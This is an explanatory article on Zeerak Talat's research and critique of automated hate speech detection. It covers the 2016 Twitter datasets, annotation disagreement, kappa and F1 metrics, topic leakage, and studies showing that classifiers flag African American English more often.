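# Zeerak Talat on the politics of content moderation and automated abuse detection

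## Zeerak Talat and how abuse is detected automatically

Zeerak Talat, who published as Zeerak Waseem until about 2021, researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They are known for early work on detecting hate speech automatically and for later criticism of such detection. In 2016 they released two collections of labelled tweets that other researchers used to train and test detection software. Since then they have argued that such software rests on political judgements and can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

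Talat studied computer science and then IT and cognition at the University of Copenhagen, and completed a doctorate at the University of Sheffield in 2021. They then held postdoctoral posts at Simon Fraser University's Digital Democracies Institute in Canada and at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. They moved to Edinburgh in November 2024, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Our Team* page. The University of Edinburgh's staff page, *Zee Talat* (2025), lists them as Chancellor's Fellow in Responsible Machine Learning and AI at the School of Informatics. On a personal website, Talat describes their research as centring "decolonial and anti-capitalist critiques" of machine learning. According to *Zeerak Talat, Dr*, a profile by the Berlin research institute HIIG, they also founded the field's main workshop. It first met in Vancouver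 in August 2017 as the Workshop on Abusive Language Online. It is now called the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, and the call for its tenth meeting, set for October 2026, lists Talat as an organiser.

The workshop's subject is part of content moderation, which is deciding which posts on a platform stay up, are hidden or are removed. Large platforms carry far more posts than their staff can read, so they use classifiers, models that assign each text to a category such as "hateful" or "not hateful". "Abusive language" is the umbrella term for what these classifiers are built to detect, including hate speech, harassment and insults.

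### From a definition to labelled posts

Work on a hate speech classifier starts with a definition. Someone has to decide which groups hate speech can target, whether an insult to one person counts, and whether the speaker's intent matters. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages. For 41 of them, the creators wrote their own definition; for 71, they borrowed one; and for 23, they reported none.

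These definitions conflict. In *Understanding Abuse*, Talat, Davidson and colleagues (2017) pointed out that some messages in Talat's own 2016 data were labelled "hate speech" although two other research teams would have called them merely derogatory or offensive. Many definitions also rely on a list of protected characteristics, such as race or religion. In *False Hopes in Automated Abuse Detection*, Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui observe that drawing up such a list is political and that the list changes as societies recognise new forms of discrimination. Platforms also revise their rules. Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, so a dataset that follows the old policy may be wrong under the new one.

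The developers then collect posts. Abuse is rare in ordinary conversation, so a random sample would give annotators thousands of harmless posts for every few abusive ones. Most teams therefore search where they expect to find abuse. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 73 datasets used keywords or hashtags, 26 drew on pages or accounts likely to receive abuse, and 25 followed users likely to send it, with many teams combining methods. Twitter, now X, was the source for 70 of the 135 datasets. Whoever picks the keywords decides what sort of abuse the model will be trained on. A search for slurs returns posts that contain them, including friendly or critical uses, but misses hostility expressed in polite words.

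Annotators need written guidelines that turn the definition into instructions. Whoever writes them must decide how much to leave to personal judgement and which labels to use. Strict rules reduce the variation between annotators but impose the rule-writer's view on all of them. Of the surveyed datasets, 34 offer a yes or no, and 24 make annotators pick exactly one of several categories. Picking one category works badly for a post that attacks Black women as Black women, since the annotator must file it under either racism or sexism. A further 54 arrange their labels in a hierarchy, but 43 of these start with a yes-or-no question, so a post labelled "no" is not classified any further.

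People then label the posts, which is called annotation. The project's leaders choose the annotators, who may be crowd workers, students, activists or the researchers themselves, and this choice affects the result. Talat and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are more likely to label racist posts as hate speech than sexist posts. They also report that research teams disagree about whether detailed guidelines help. One team found them useful for subtle distinctions, while another found that they did not make non-experts more reliable.

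The leaders must also decide what to do when annotators disagree. A common method is a majority vote, which labels a text "hateful" if two of three annotators say so and discards the third annotator's label. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, a position paper that Talat co-wrote, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) examined newer approaches that keep the disagreement as information. But Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argued in *Subjective Isms?* that accepting each annotator's view as valid suits tasks like judging a text's sentiment, but may be inappropriate for hate speech, where it would treat every position on racism or sexism as equally valid. They argued that researchers need a theory of what hate is, separate from whether a text offends a given reader.

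### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually report how often their annotators agreed, but a raw percentage flatters them when abuse is rare. Two people who mark nearly everything as harmless will agree most of the time, even if they never agree on which posts are hateful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

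Suppose two annotators each call 10 of 100 tweets hateful and agree on 90 of the 100. The chance that both would call a tweet hateful is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both would call it harmless is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is so low because 85 of the 90 tweets they agree on are harmless ones. They agree that the other 5 are hateful, but each also calls 5 tweets hateful that the other calls harmless, so they agree on a third of the 15 tweets that at least one of them called hateful.

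A real dataset with a similar percentage agreement has a very different kappa. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), two annotators agreed on 94% of comments, and kappa was 0.87. Those figures imply a chance agreement of only about 0.54, so toxic and non-toxic comments were much closer to evenly split than in the invented example. The annotators were also the paper's two authors, and they worked from a definition they had chosen together. Kappa measures consistency between people, so it can be high because the annotators share a point of view.

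The same caution applies to a comparison in *Understanding Abuse*. Talat and colleagues contrast 93% agreement in a study of cyberbullying with kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for hate speech, harassment and offensive language, and suggest that cyberbullying is easier to label because it has an identifiable victim. The explanation is plausible, but percentage agreement and kappa are on different scales. Agreement of 93% would give a kappa of about 0.61 if each annotator marked a tenth of the posts as bullying, and about 0.86 if each marked half.

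### Training, thresholds and flags

Training adjusts the numerical weights inside a model until its outputs match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. Developers choose the type of model, the objective function (the measure of error that training reduces), and the input, which may be the words of the post alone or may also include the conversation around it and the people involved. In *Points of Failure*, slides for a talk, Talat (2020) contrasted designers' hopes of addressing nuanced matters such as stereotyping with what a model does, which is find correlations between tokens (words or pieces of words) and labels. If most training posts with a certain word are labelled "hateful", that word will tend to raise the score of later posts that contain it, regardless of who wrote them or why.

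Some newer systems skip this training and instead prompt a large language model to find toxic comments. The Balkan study tested models this way and checked their answers against human labels the models had not seen. Someone still has to write the prompt and produce the labels, so the choices about definition and annotation remain.

A classifier typically produces a score, and the platform must set a threshold above which a post gets a flag. Four terms describe the results:

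- A false positive is an acceptable post that the classifier flags as abusive.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are abusive.
- Recall is the share of all abusive posts that the classifier finds.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 posts are abusive, and a platform tries the same classifier at two thresholds.

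| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 50 |
| False positives | 70 | 10 |
| Abusive posts missed | 20 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The two settings have almost the same F1 score but affect users very differently. The low threshold wrongly flags seven times as many acceptable posts, and the high one misses more than twice as much abuse. Choosing between them means deciding which mistake is worse, and the F1 score doesn't measure that. All these figures are also calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If the annotators mistook a joke between friends for an insult, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

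Finally, the platform can remove a flagged post automatically, hide it, or send it to a human moderator. Human review is an imperfect safeguard. Moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), a summary of research led by the doctoral student Tania Chatterjee. That leaves about 19 seconds for each item, without breaks. The moderators often prioritise whatever takes least time, so harmful posts can stay up and inoffensive ones can come down. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) adds that companies outsource much of this work to countries such as the Philippines and Kenya, while people in the Global North largely develop the algorithms and guidelines.

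### The 2017 typology

A label like "abusive" covers posts that have little in common. In *Understanding Abuse*, Talat, Thomas Davidson, Dana Warmsley and Ingmar Weber reduced the differences between hate speech, cyberbullying and related categories to two distinctions. The first is whether the abuse is directed at a specific person or entity, or generalised to a group such as an ethnic minority. The second is whether it is explicit, meaning unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, or implicit. They illustrated the four resulting combinations with examples from earlier research.

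| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "You're a sad little f*ck" | "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" |
| Generalised | A comment that wishes for missiles to hit Tel Aviv and calls for killing a group of people there, named by a slur | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

The typology was practical advice for other researchers. Detecting abuse aimed at one person requires methods that identify the target through usernames, proper names and pronouns. The vocabulary of generalised abuse differs from one targeted group to another. A dictionary of offensive terms helps detect explicit abuse, but Talat and colleagues warned against relying on it alone, because people also use such terms colloquially and members of targeted groups use them among themselves.

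Implicit abuse is harder to detect because the information that makes it abusive often lies outside the text. The lawn-mowing remark contains no offensive word. To see the insult, a reader has to know that "them" refers to an ethnic group and recognise the stereotype. In another of the paper's examples, a commenter sarcastically praises the breathtaking intelligence of a beauty pageant contestant who had just given a poor answer to a question. The same sentence could be sincere under a video of a chess champion. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give it the same score in both places, so it will be wrong in one of them however much data its developers collect.

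Code words create a similar difficulty. Users of the forum 4chan began writing "skypes" in place of a slur against Jews and "Google" in place of one against Black people. Both words are far more often used innocently, so adding them to a list of banned terms would mostly catch posts about software and search engines. The paper suggested giving models information beyond the text, including characteristics of the people involved. It also called for better labelled data, which is hard to get because annotators without the background knowledge miss the abuse too.

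The typology also has a political side. Talat and colleagues expected platforms to be more interested in explicit abuse, and activists, campaigners and journalists to have more reason to look for implicit abuse. They also expected victims of targeted abuse to report it more often, which would make platforms more likely to act on it than on hostility towards a whole group. A system could perform well on the abuse its operator cares about and miss much of the rest.

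### Talat's three claims

Talat's criticism of automated moderation rests on three claims about this process.

The definition of abuse is political. It depends on context and on which person or institution has the power to set it. In the October 2020 slides *The fallouts of abusive language detection*, Talat (2020) wrote of the "definitional power" of the word "toxic", which many moderation tools use to label rude or harmful comments.

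Talat, Lulz and colleagues (2021) argued in *Disembodied Machine Learning* that datasets encode the subjective viewpoints of the people who make them, and that these viewpoints determine the possible outcomes of any model trained on the data.

Automated moderation can harm marginalised people, including those it is supposed to protect. According to the 2020 slides, one way it does this is by penalising minority dialects. In their doctoral thesis, *It ain't all good* (2021), Talat concluded that moderation systems centre on the experiences of some people at the expense of others, often those already marginalised.

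## The 2016 tweet collections and who decides what is hateful

Talat's first datasets are a good test of the claim that a dataset carries the viewpoint of the people who make it. While a student, Talat built the first one with Dirk Hovy of the University of Copenhagen. Their paper, *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Talat and Hovy, 2016), presented 16,914 tweets that they had labelled as sexist, racist or neither. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) called it by far the most frequently used dataset for detecting abuse. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society, lists Talat and Hovy's paper among three from 2016 that won its Test-of-Time award (ACL, 2026). Talat told the University of Edinburgh that the award was also a signal that early work by students can have a large impact.

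Talat and Hovy objected that platforms' heavy reliance on people to review posts introduced "subjective notions" of hate speech, and they wanted rules to replace personal impressions. They began by searching Twitter by hand for slurs and for terms people use about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. From the results they picked out frequent terms and a few prolific users. They collected 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled part of them. Their 17 search terms included "feminazi", "islam terrorism", "arab terror", "victim card" and "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets.

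| Label | Tweets | Share | Users who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 3,383 | 20.0% | 613 |
| Racist | 1,972 | 11.7% | 9 |
| Neither | 11,559 | 68.3% | 614 |

They left the classes unequal in size to keep the dataset realistic, but almost a third of its tweets are hateful. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.1% to 3% of all tweets are abusive.

### The eleven criteria

The labels are based on eleven criteria. Talat and Hovy derived some of them from Peggy McIntosh's essay on white privilege, which describes advantages white people have in everyday life. In their reading, these privileges mark white people as important, guarantee them an audience and keep them safe. They negated the privileges to find ways in which people undercut minorities. For example, the guarantee of an audience seems to have become the criterion about silencing a minority, and the guarantee of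 safety seems to have become the one about attacks. They drew the remaining criteria from what they called common sense.

A tweet counted as offensive if it met any one of the criteria. The simplest was the use of a racial or sexist slur. Others covered attacks on a minority, attempts to silence it, negative stereotypes, the promotion of hate speech or violent crime, and the defence of xenophobia or sexism. Three concerned the quality of an argument: criticism of a minority "without a well founded argument", criticism that relied on a straw man, and unfounded claims that distorted how people see a minority. The last two covered "problematic" hashtags and offensive screen names. A screen name counted only when the tweet was ambiguous and its topic fell under another criterion.

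Some of these criteria require annotators to judge a political argument. Suppose a tweet blames immigrants for rising rents. Whether that argument is well founded depends on disputed economic evidence, and the annotator has only the tweet to go on. Two annotators with different views on immigration could apply the rule carefully and choose opposite labels. The criterion also covers only criticism of minorities, so it would not apply to an equally weak argument against a majority. Annotators also have to interpret "minority". Women are not a numerical minority in most countries, yet a fifth of the dataset is labelled "sexist", so the word must refer to power more than to numbers.

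Talat and Hovy admitted that problematic hashtags were much less clear than most of the criteria on their list. They defined them as terms that meet at least one of the other criteria, so the annotator has to make the same judgements again. One of their examples was #BanIslam, which Khurana and colleagues (2022) discuss as a difficult case in *Hate Speech Criteria*. Dutch law protects the members of a religion but leaves ample room for negative statements about the religion itself, and the hashtag might target only the religion. Khurana and colleagues still think it can clearly harm Muslims, and find it hard to see how it would help a useful public debate. An annotator who labels it hateful has weighed harm against free expression in a similar way, probably without writing it down.

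### The dispute over the cooking show

Talat and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves, then asked an outside reviewer to check their labels to reduce bias. They describe her as a 25-year-old woman who studied gender studies and was a feminist but not an activist. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84, which is high for this kind of task. Most of the disagreements (85%) concerned sexism, and 98% of the reviewer's changes moved a tweet to "neither".

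Two tweets about *My Kitchen Rules* illustrate the disagreement between the authors and the reviewer. One called something "horrible" and carried the hashtags #lemontarts and #MKR. The authors had labelled it sexist, but the reviewer saw no sexism in it. In the other, a viewer told a contestant named Kat that everyone else had fought hard too. The authors thought the viewer was singling out a woman, while the reviewer took it as a remark about the contestants' effort. The reviewer was a feminist, so the disagreement was hardly between political camps. When a tweet lacked context, the authors often presumed sexism and the reviewer tended not to.

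The kappa of 0.84 is also no evidence that the 11,559 "neither" labels were right. Talat later disclosed that the reviewer had checked only the tweets that the authors had labelled hateful. The reviewer could remove or change those labels, but could not find abuse that the authors had missed.

### From search terms to signals

Talat and Hovy trained a logistic regression classifier on the labels, which gives each feature of a text a weight and adds the weights up. It achieved an F1 score of 73.89 using sequences of up to four characters, and 64.58 using whole words. Adding the user's gender to the character sequences raised the score only to 73.93, and adding location lowered it. They could not identify the gender of nearly half the users, so this was a weak test of whether such information helps.

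Of the model's twenty most heavily weighted signals for racism, six are single letters. The other fourteen, such as "isla", "slam" and "musl", all occur in "Islam" or "Muslim". Talat and Hovy noticed that these are pieces of ordinary words, whereas the signals for sexism included pieces of a gendered slur. They also noticed that the most frequent words in the racist class are ones people need to discuss Islam at all, and that their own sampling had shaped the topics.

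This result follows from how they collected the data. One search term paired Islam with terrorism, and nine accounts wrote every tweet in the racist class. Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account, with the display name "Vile Islam", had written 99% of those tweets. The class was mostly about Islam and contained few examples of other kinds of racism, so a model could score well on it by recognising the topic.

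Wiegand and colleagues found the same problem in the sexist class. They compared six datasets and expected lower scores where fewer of the abusive posts contained an abusive word, because implicit abuse is harder to detect. Only 44% of the abusive tweets in Talat and Hovy's dataset contained such a word, yet a standard classifier reached an F1 score of 80.5 on it, about nine points more than on a dataset where the share was 51%. The high score was due to the tweets' topics. Many were about women in sport, and the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer".

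To test this, they trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. On inspection, no more than 5% of the 500 were, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flags were false positives. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered the F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7.

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets among the 14,949 they could still download. They calculated that a program could reach an F1 score of 87% by labelling those two users' tweets hateful and all others harmless, without looking at what the tweets said. That is higher than the score of Talat and Hovy's own classifier.

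Two published systems had reported F1 scores above 90 on this dataset. Arango and colleagues found that both had let information from the test data leak into training, and correcting this reduced the scores to 73 and 80. When they then split the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets, the scores fell to 44 and 35, and the weaker system detected only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. This was a severe test, because the dominant racist account had to stay in the training set and all the test tweets came from unfamiliar authors. However, moderation software regularly has to classify posts by unfamiliar authors.

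Their attempt to fix the dataset supports the diagnosis. They capped each user at 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. Training two systems on the result, which had half as many examples, raised their F1 scores for hateful posts in a third dataset from about 21 to 53 and 62. The added tweets also brought new topics and other people's labels, so the cap may not explain the whole gain.

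The critics could trace these faults partly because Talat and Hovy had documented their method carefully, as Wiegand and colleagues acknowledged. Later researchers have less of the data to work with because Talat and Hovy released the tweets' ID numbers instead of their text, so a tweet disappeared from the dataset once its author or Twitter deleted it. Madukwe, Gao and Xue report in *In Data We Trust* (2020) that by June 2020 they could retrieve none of the first collection and only 2,412 tweets from the second.

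### Activists and crowd workers

Talat made that second collection later in 2016 to find out how much the choice of annotators matters. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Talat (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists and workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower both label the same 6,909 tweets, drawn from the pool collected for the first paper. Talat called the activists experts and the CrowdFlower workers amateurs. The activists used the eleven criteria. Talat also added a label for tweets that are both racist and sexist, following the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's argument that combined forms of oppression can differ from each form alone.

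| Label | Activists | Crowd majority |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | 1.41% | 5.80% |
| Sexism | 13.08% | 19.00% |
| Both | 0.70% | 1.50% |
| Total hateful | 15.2% (about 1,050 tweets) | 26.3% (about 1,820 tweets) |

The crowd workers labelled some 770 more tweets as hateful than the activists did, and applied the label "racism" four times as often. They did so despite seeing fewer doubtful cases, because the activists could skip tweets they were unsure about and Talat did not show the skipped tweets to the crowd. Talat concluded that hate speech is hard to label without intimate knowledge of it, but the study did not test why the groups differed.

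The crowd's majority label agreed poorly with the activists' label, with a kappa of 0.34, but kappa rose to 0.70 where the crowd workers were unanimous. Part of the rise is probably a selection effect, since tweets that get unanimous labels tend to be easy to judge. Talat suggested that experts could concentrate on the tweets that divide the crowd, which would save them effort and exposure to abuse. This method would miss any prejudice that the whole crowd shares.

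Agreement with the first dataset was lower still. The two collections had 2,876 tweets in common, and the mean kappa between the new annotators and the old labels was 0.14. Most of the disagreements were over tweets that Talat and Hovy had labelled as hate speech and the new annotators had not.

That low figure depends on very few tweets. Talat and Hovy had labelled 2,780 of the shared tweets "neither", 95 sexist and only one racist. If the new annotators had confirmed 8 of those 96 hateful labels and added none of their own, they would have agreed with the old labels on 97% of the tweets, but kappa would still have been about 0.15. The comparison is good evidence that other people rejected many of the old "sexist" labels in this sample, but it provides almost none about the racist class. The sample was also not random, since the order in which a database returned the tweets determined the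 overlap.

Talat then trained classifiers on each group's labels. With character sequences as input, the model trained on the activists' labels had an F1 score of 91.24, compared with 86.41 for the model trained on the crowd's. Talat reported that expert annotations produce better systems. But Talat tested each model on labels from the same group that had labeled its training data, so the scores do not show whose labels are right.

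The activists' labels were also easier to score well on, because they contained less hate speech. The paper's baseline, whose figures match a model that labels every tweet harmless, scored 77.77 on the activists' labels and 70.84 on the crowd's. The model trained on the crowd's labels improved on its baseline by 15.6 points, slightly more than the 13.5 points gained by the model trained on the activists' labels. Talat recognized part of this problem and warned that some features earned high F1 scores without detecting the rarer classes.

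In both papers, Talat treated subjectivity as a fault to be reduced, first through criteria and then through expertise and more annotators. Talat concedes in the second paper that the first dataset "may suffer from personal bias". Calling the activists "experts" was also a choice of viewpoint, though a defensible one, since people who campaign against racism are likely to know its stereotypes and code words. But someone who rejects their understanding of racism would not accept their labels as the standard, and an F1 score could not settle that dispute. Talat later abandoned the goal of objectivity altogether.

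### Choosing a viewpoint openly

Other researchers have proposed that dataset creators decide in advance how to handle subjectivity. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, dataset creators ask annotators for their own opinions to record the range of beliefs, which is what a researcher needs to study how people perceive hate speech. In prescriptive annotation, they ask annotators to set their opinions aside and apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, as a platform needs when it wants to enforce its policy.

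They demonstrated the difference with 60 crowd workers in Britain, randomly divided into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets, chosen because earlier annotators had split two to one over them.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked to apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
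| Asked to apply a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made a large difference, even on tweets selected for being contentious. The short definition had no measurable effect, which suggests that people fill the gaps in a brief rule with their own views.

By this standard, Röttger and colleagues judged Talat and Hovy's dataset "not clearly aligned" with either approach. Its criteria are detailed enough to look prescriptive, but several, such as the one on problematic hashtags, leave room for personal opinion. As a result, the labels neither reflect one belief consistently nor capture a range of beliefs. By contrast, they rated a 2021 dataset that Talat co-created as strongly prescriptive because it had precise definitions, very detailed guidelines and an expert to resolve disagreements.

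Both prescriptive and descriptive annotation involve a political choice. In prescriptive annotation, whoever writes the guidelines makes that choice, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can disregard marginalised people if it leaves them out. The advantage of this approach is that outsiders can read the guidelines and object. In descriptive annotation, the choice is whose opinions to collect, and representing a population properly could take dozens or hundreds of annotators for each post.

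Khurana and colleagues break the definition itself into five decisions:

- which groups can be targets;
- whether dominant groups count, and if so, whether under stricter conditions;
- whether the speaker's identity or role matters;
- what kind of reference to the group the post must contain, such as a slur or a stereotype;
- which possible consequences matter, such as insult, discrimination or violence.

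A system's definition of hate speech should depend on its purpose. A system that supports law enforcement in Belgium would have to treat language as a protected characteristic, while one in the Netherlands would not. A platform may want a broader definition than a prosecutor would.

Talat and Hovy's definition was the most complete of the 20 that Khurana and colleagues compared in this way. It specifies four of the five elements and is one of only four definitions that explicitly concern non-dominant groups. This is consistent with Röttger's verdict, because a definition can address an element and still leave the annotator to interpret it. The element it lacks is the speaker, which none of the 20 definitions takes into account. A rule that counts any racial slur as offensive has no exception for people who use a slur about their own group.

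### Language models with political personas

Viewpoint also affects how prompted large language models classify posts. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models each answer a 62-question political test in the role of each of 200,000 invented personas. They then selected the most extreme personas and had the models adopt them to classify posts and memes as harmful or not.

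The personas barely changed overall performance, but they did change which posts the models flagged. On 10,000 text posts, the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-32B was 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% on average with one. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, labelled 31.5% of the posts as hate speech with authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% with libertarian-left ones.

The gap widened on 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful towards political groups. The same model detected more of the hate aimed at its persona's own side. With left-wing personas, it detected 70% of the hate aimed at liberals and 63% of the hate aimed at right-wingers, compared with 51% and 76% with right-wing personas. The smallest text model, Llama-3.1-8B, instead flagged more posts with left-wing personas, whichever group was the target.

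The personas were deliberately extreme, and the political test reduces ideology to two dimensions drawn from Western politics. The models were also well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the effect may be larger or smaller in those systems. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy can be nearly identical even when decisions about whom to protect differ.

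## How filters can penalise the people they are meant to protect

A classifier can treat groups unequally even without being given a political persona. Training data collected through keyword searches contains many slurs and insults, some of which are common in one group's everyday speech. Annotators from outside the group may read its posts as hostile. The model then learns that these words, and others that often appear with them, predict the label "abusive". On a live platform, it flags the group's ordinary conversation. Even if it gives identical posts identical scores, it may flag one group more often because that group uses the words more.

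Most of the evidence concerns African American English and reclaimed slurs. African American English is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar and vocabulary. Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility.

### A white standard of respectability

Talat, James Thorne and Joachim Bingel raised the problem in a 2018 book chapter, *Bridging the Gaps*. They criticised a dataset that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues had built to separate hate speech from merely offensive language in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). Three of that paper's four authors had also written the 2017 typology with Talat.

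Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, a list of hateful terms that internet users compile. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used such terms, and drew about 25,000 of those users' tweets that contained one. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, and by majority vote 5% were hate speech, 76% were offensive and about 17% were neither. The researchers knew that some African Americans use the n-word ending in "a" in everyday conversation, and they told the workers that no single word made a tweet hateful. The workers could have labelled friendly uses "neither", but many chose "offensive".

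Talat, Thorne and Bingel argued that these labels imposed a white standard of respectability, under which almost every use of the n-word counted as abuse. In the slides for a later talk, *All that Glitters ain't Gold*, Talat (2023) quoted a definition of respectability politics as the practice of judging a marginalised group's worth by comparing its conduct with values that only the dominant group has set. Here, outsiders' discomfort with a word determines how a model will treat the people who use it.

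Davidson later replied, with other co-authors, that platforms should indeed not penalise African Americans for using the word, but that the criticism did not resolve the harder case of a white user applying it to a Black user. Talat's view of the dataset also softened. In the thesis, Talat credited the "offensive" label with leaving room for speech that mainstream norms reject but that isn't hateful, which the 2016 criteria had not done. The label protects such speech only if the platform removes hateful posts and leaves offensive ones up.

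The chapter's technical proposal was multi-task learning, which trains one model on several datasets at once. Talat's 2016 collections use the labels "racism" and "sexism", while the 2017 dataset uses "hate speech" and "offensive", so merging the datasets would be awkward. A multi-task model usually has some layers that all the tasks share and a separate output for each set of labels. Examples from each dataset adjust the shared layers, so those layers have to capture patterns useful for both sets of labels.

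Such datasets differ greatly. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes F1 scores falling by about 30 points when researchers tested models on a different hate speech dataset from the one used in training. It also cites a comparison of word meanings in which "hate speech" in the 2017 dataset was very unlike "racism" and "sexism" in Talat's data. According to Talat's thesis, the multi-task model could carry over from one cultural context to the other, but this seemed to reduce its accuracy somewhat on the original data. Such a model still can't determine which labels are fair to speakers of African American English. Combining datasets would cancel their biases only if those biases pointed in different directions.

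### The same gap in five datasets

A test the following year suggested that they mostly point the same way. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets: Talat's two, the 2017 dataset, one of about 20,000 tweets that Jennifer Golbeck's team had labelled for harassment, and one of about 92,000 tweets from Antigoni Founta's team.

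Davidson and colleagues then needed tweets in different varieties of English. Earlier researchers had used tweet locations and neighbourhood census data to estimate how closely a tweet's language resembled that of different ethnic groups. Davidson's team kept users whose tweets scored at least 80% on average for Black or for white language. This gave them 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each set and calculated the average share that each classifier flagged.

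| Training dataset and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy: racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Talat and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Talat, activists' labels: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017 dataset: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 2017 dataset: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta: hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
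| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The classifiers gave only one label, "racism" from Talat and Hovy's data, more often to white-aligned tweets than to black-aligned ones. They rarely gave it to either group, probably because few of the racist training examples contained anti-Black language. The classifier trained on activists' labels flagged few tweets overall, but it labelled black-aligned tweets sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. This complicates Talat's earlier advice to rely on experts. Davidson and colleagues concluded that activists may be prone to the same biases as academics and crowd workers.

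### Bias or a difference in content?

These figures measure how often the classifiers flagged tweets. The study could not measure how often they did so wrongly, because nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse. If the black-aligned tweets contained more sexist remarks, a perfect classifier would also flag more of them. Inferred dialect is only a proxy for race, since many African Americans do not write in African American English and some other people do. The method that sorted the tweets may also have relied on some of the same words that the classifiers treated as signs of abuse. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged these problems and could not rule out that real differences in content explained the results.

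They tried to narrow the possibilities by comparing only tweets that shared a particular word. The n-word ending in "a" appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with the word, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled 57.8% of the black-aligned ones hate speech and 41.8% offensive. For white-aligned tweets, the figures were 64.5% and 34.7%. The two labels covered more than 99% of these tweets in each group, which strongly supports the complaint in *Bridging the Gaps*. The classifier treated the groups almost alike when the word was present, but the word was fifteen times as common in black-aligned tweets.

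Talat and Hovy's dataset had a similar fault. The classifier trained on it labelled as sexist 96% of the black-aligned tweets and 94% of the white-aligned tweets that contained a common insult for women, which people also use casually.

But individual words explain only part of the gap. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset gave one of the two negative labels to 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. The two words the researchers tested appeared in at most 3.95% of black-aligned tweets and at least 0.5% of white-aligned ones, so they can account for at most about 3.5 of those points. Other slurs, harmless features of dialect and real differences in content could all contribute to the rest. The researchers suspected harmless features but did not examine which ones the classifiers had learned.

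In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, published the same year, Sap, Card and colleagues found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. In the 2017 dataset, the correlation with the label "offensive" was 0.42. Models trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, or if its author identified as African American. The result for self-identified authors does not depend on guessing race from vocabulary, although the content of their tweets could still differ from that of other tweets.

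In their experiment, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English. The tweets were the same either way, so a difference in what the groups write cannot explain this. The annotators' assumptions about the speaker must have affected the labels. The experiment doesn't prove that the more lenient label was always right, but it is the best evidence here that missing context creates part of the bias.

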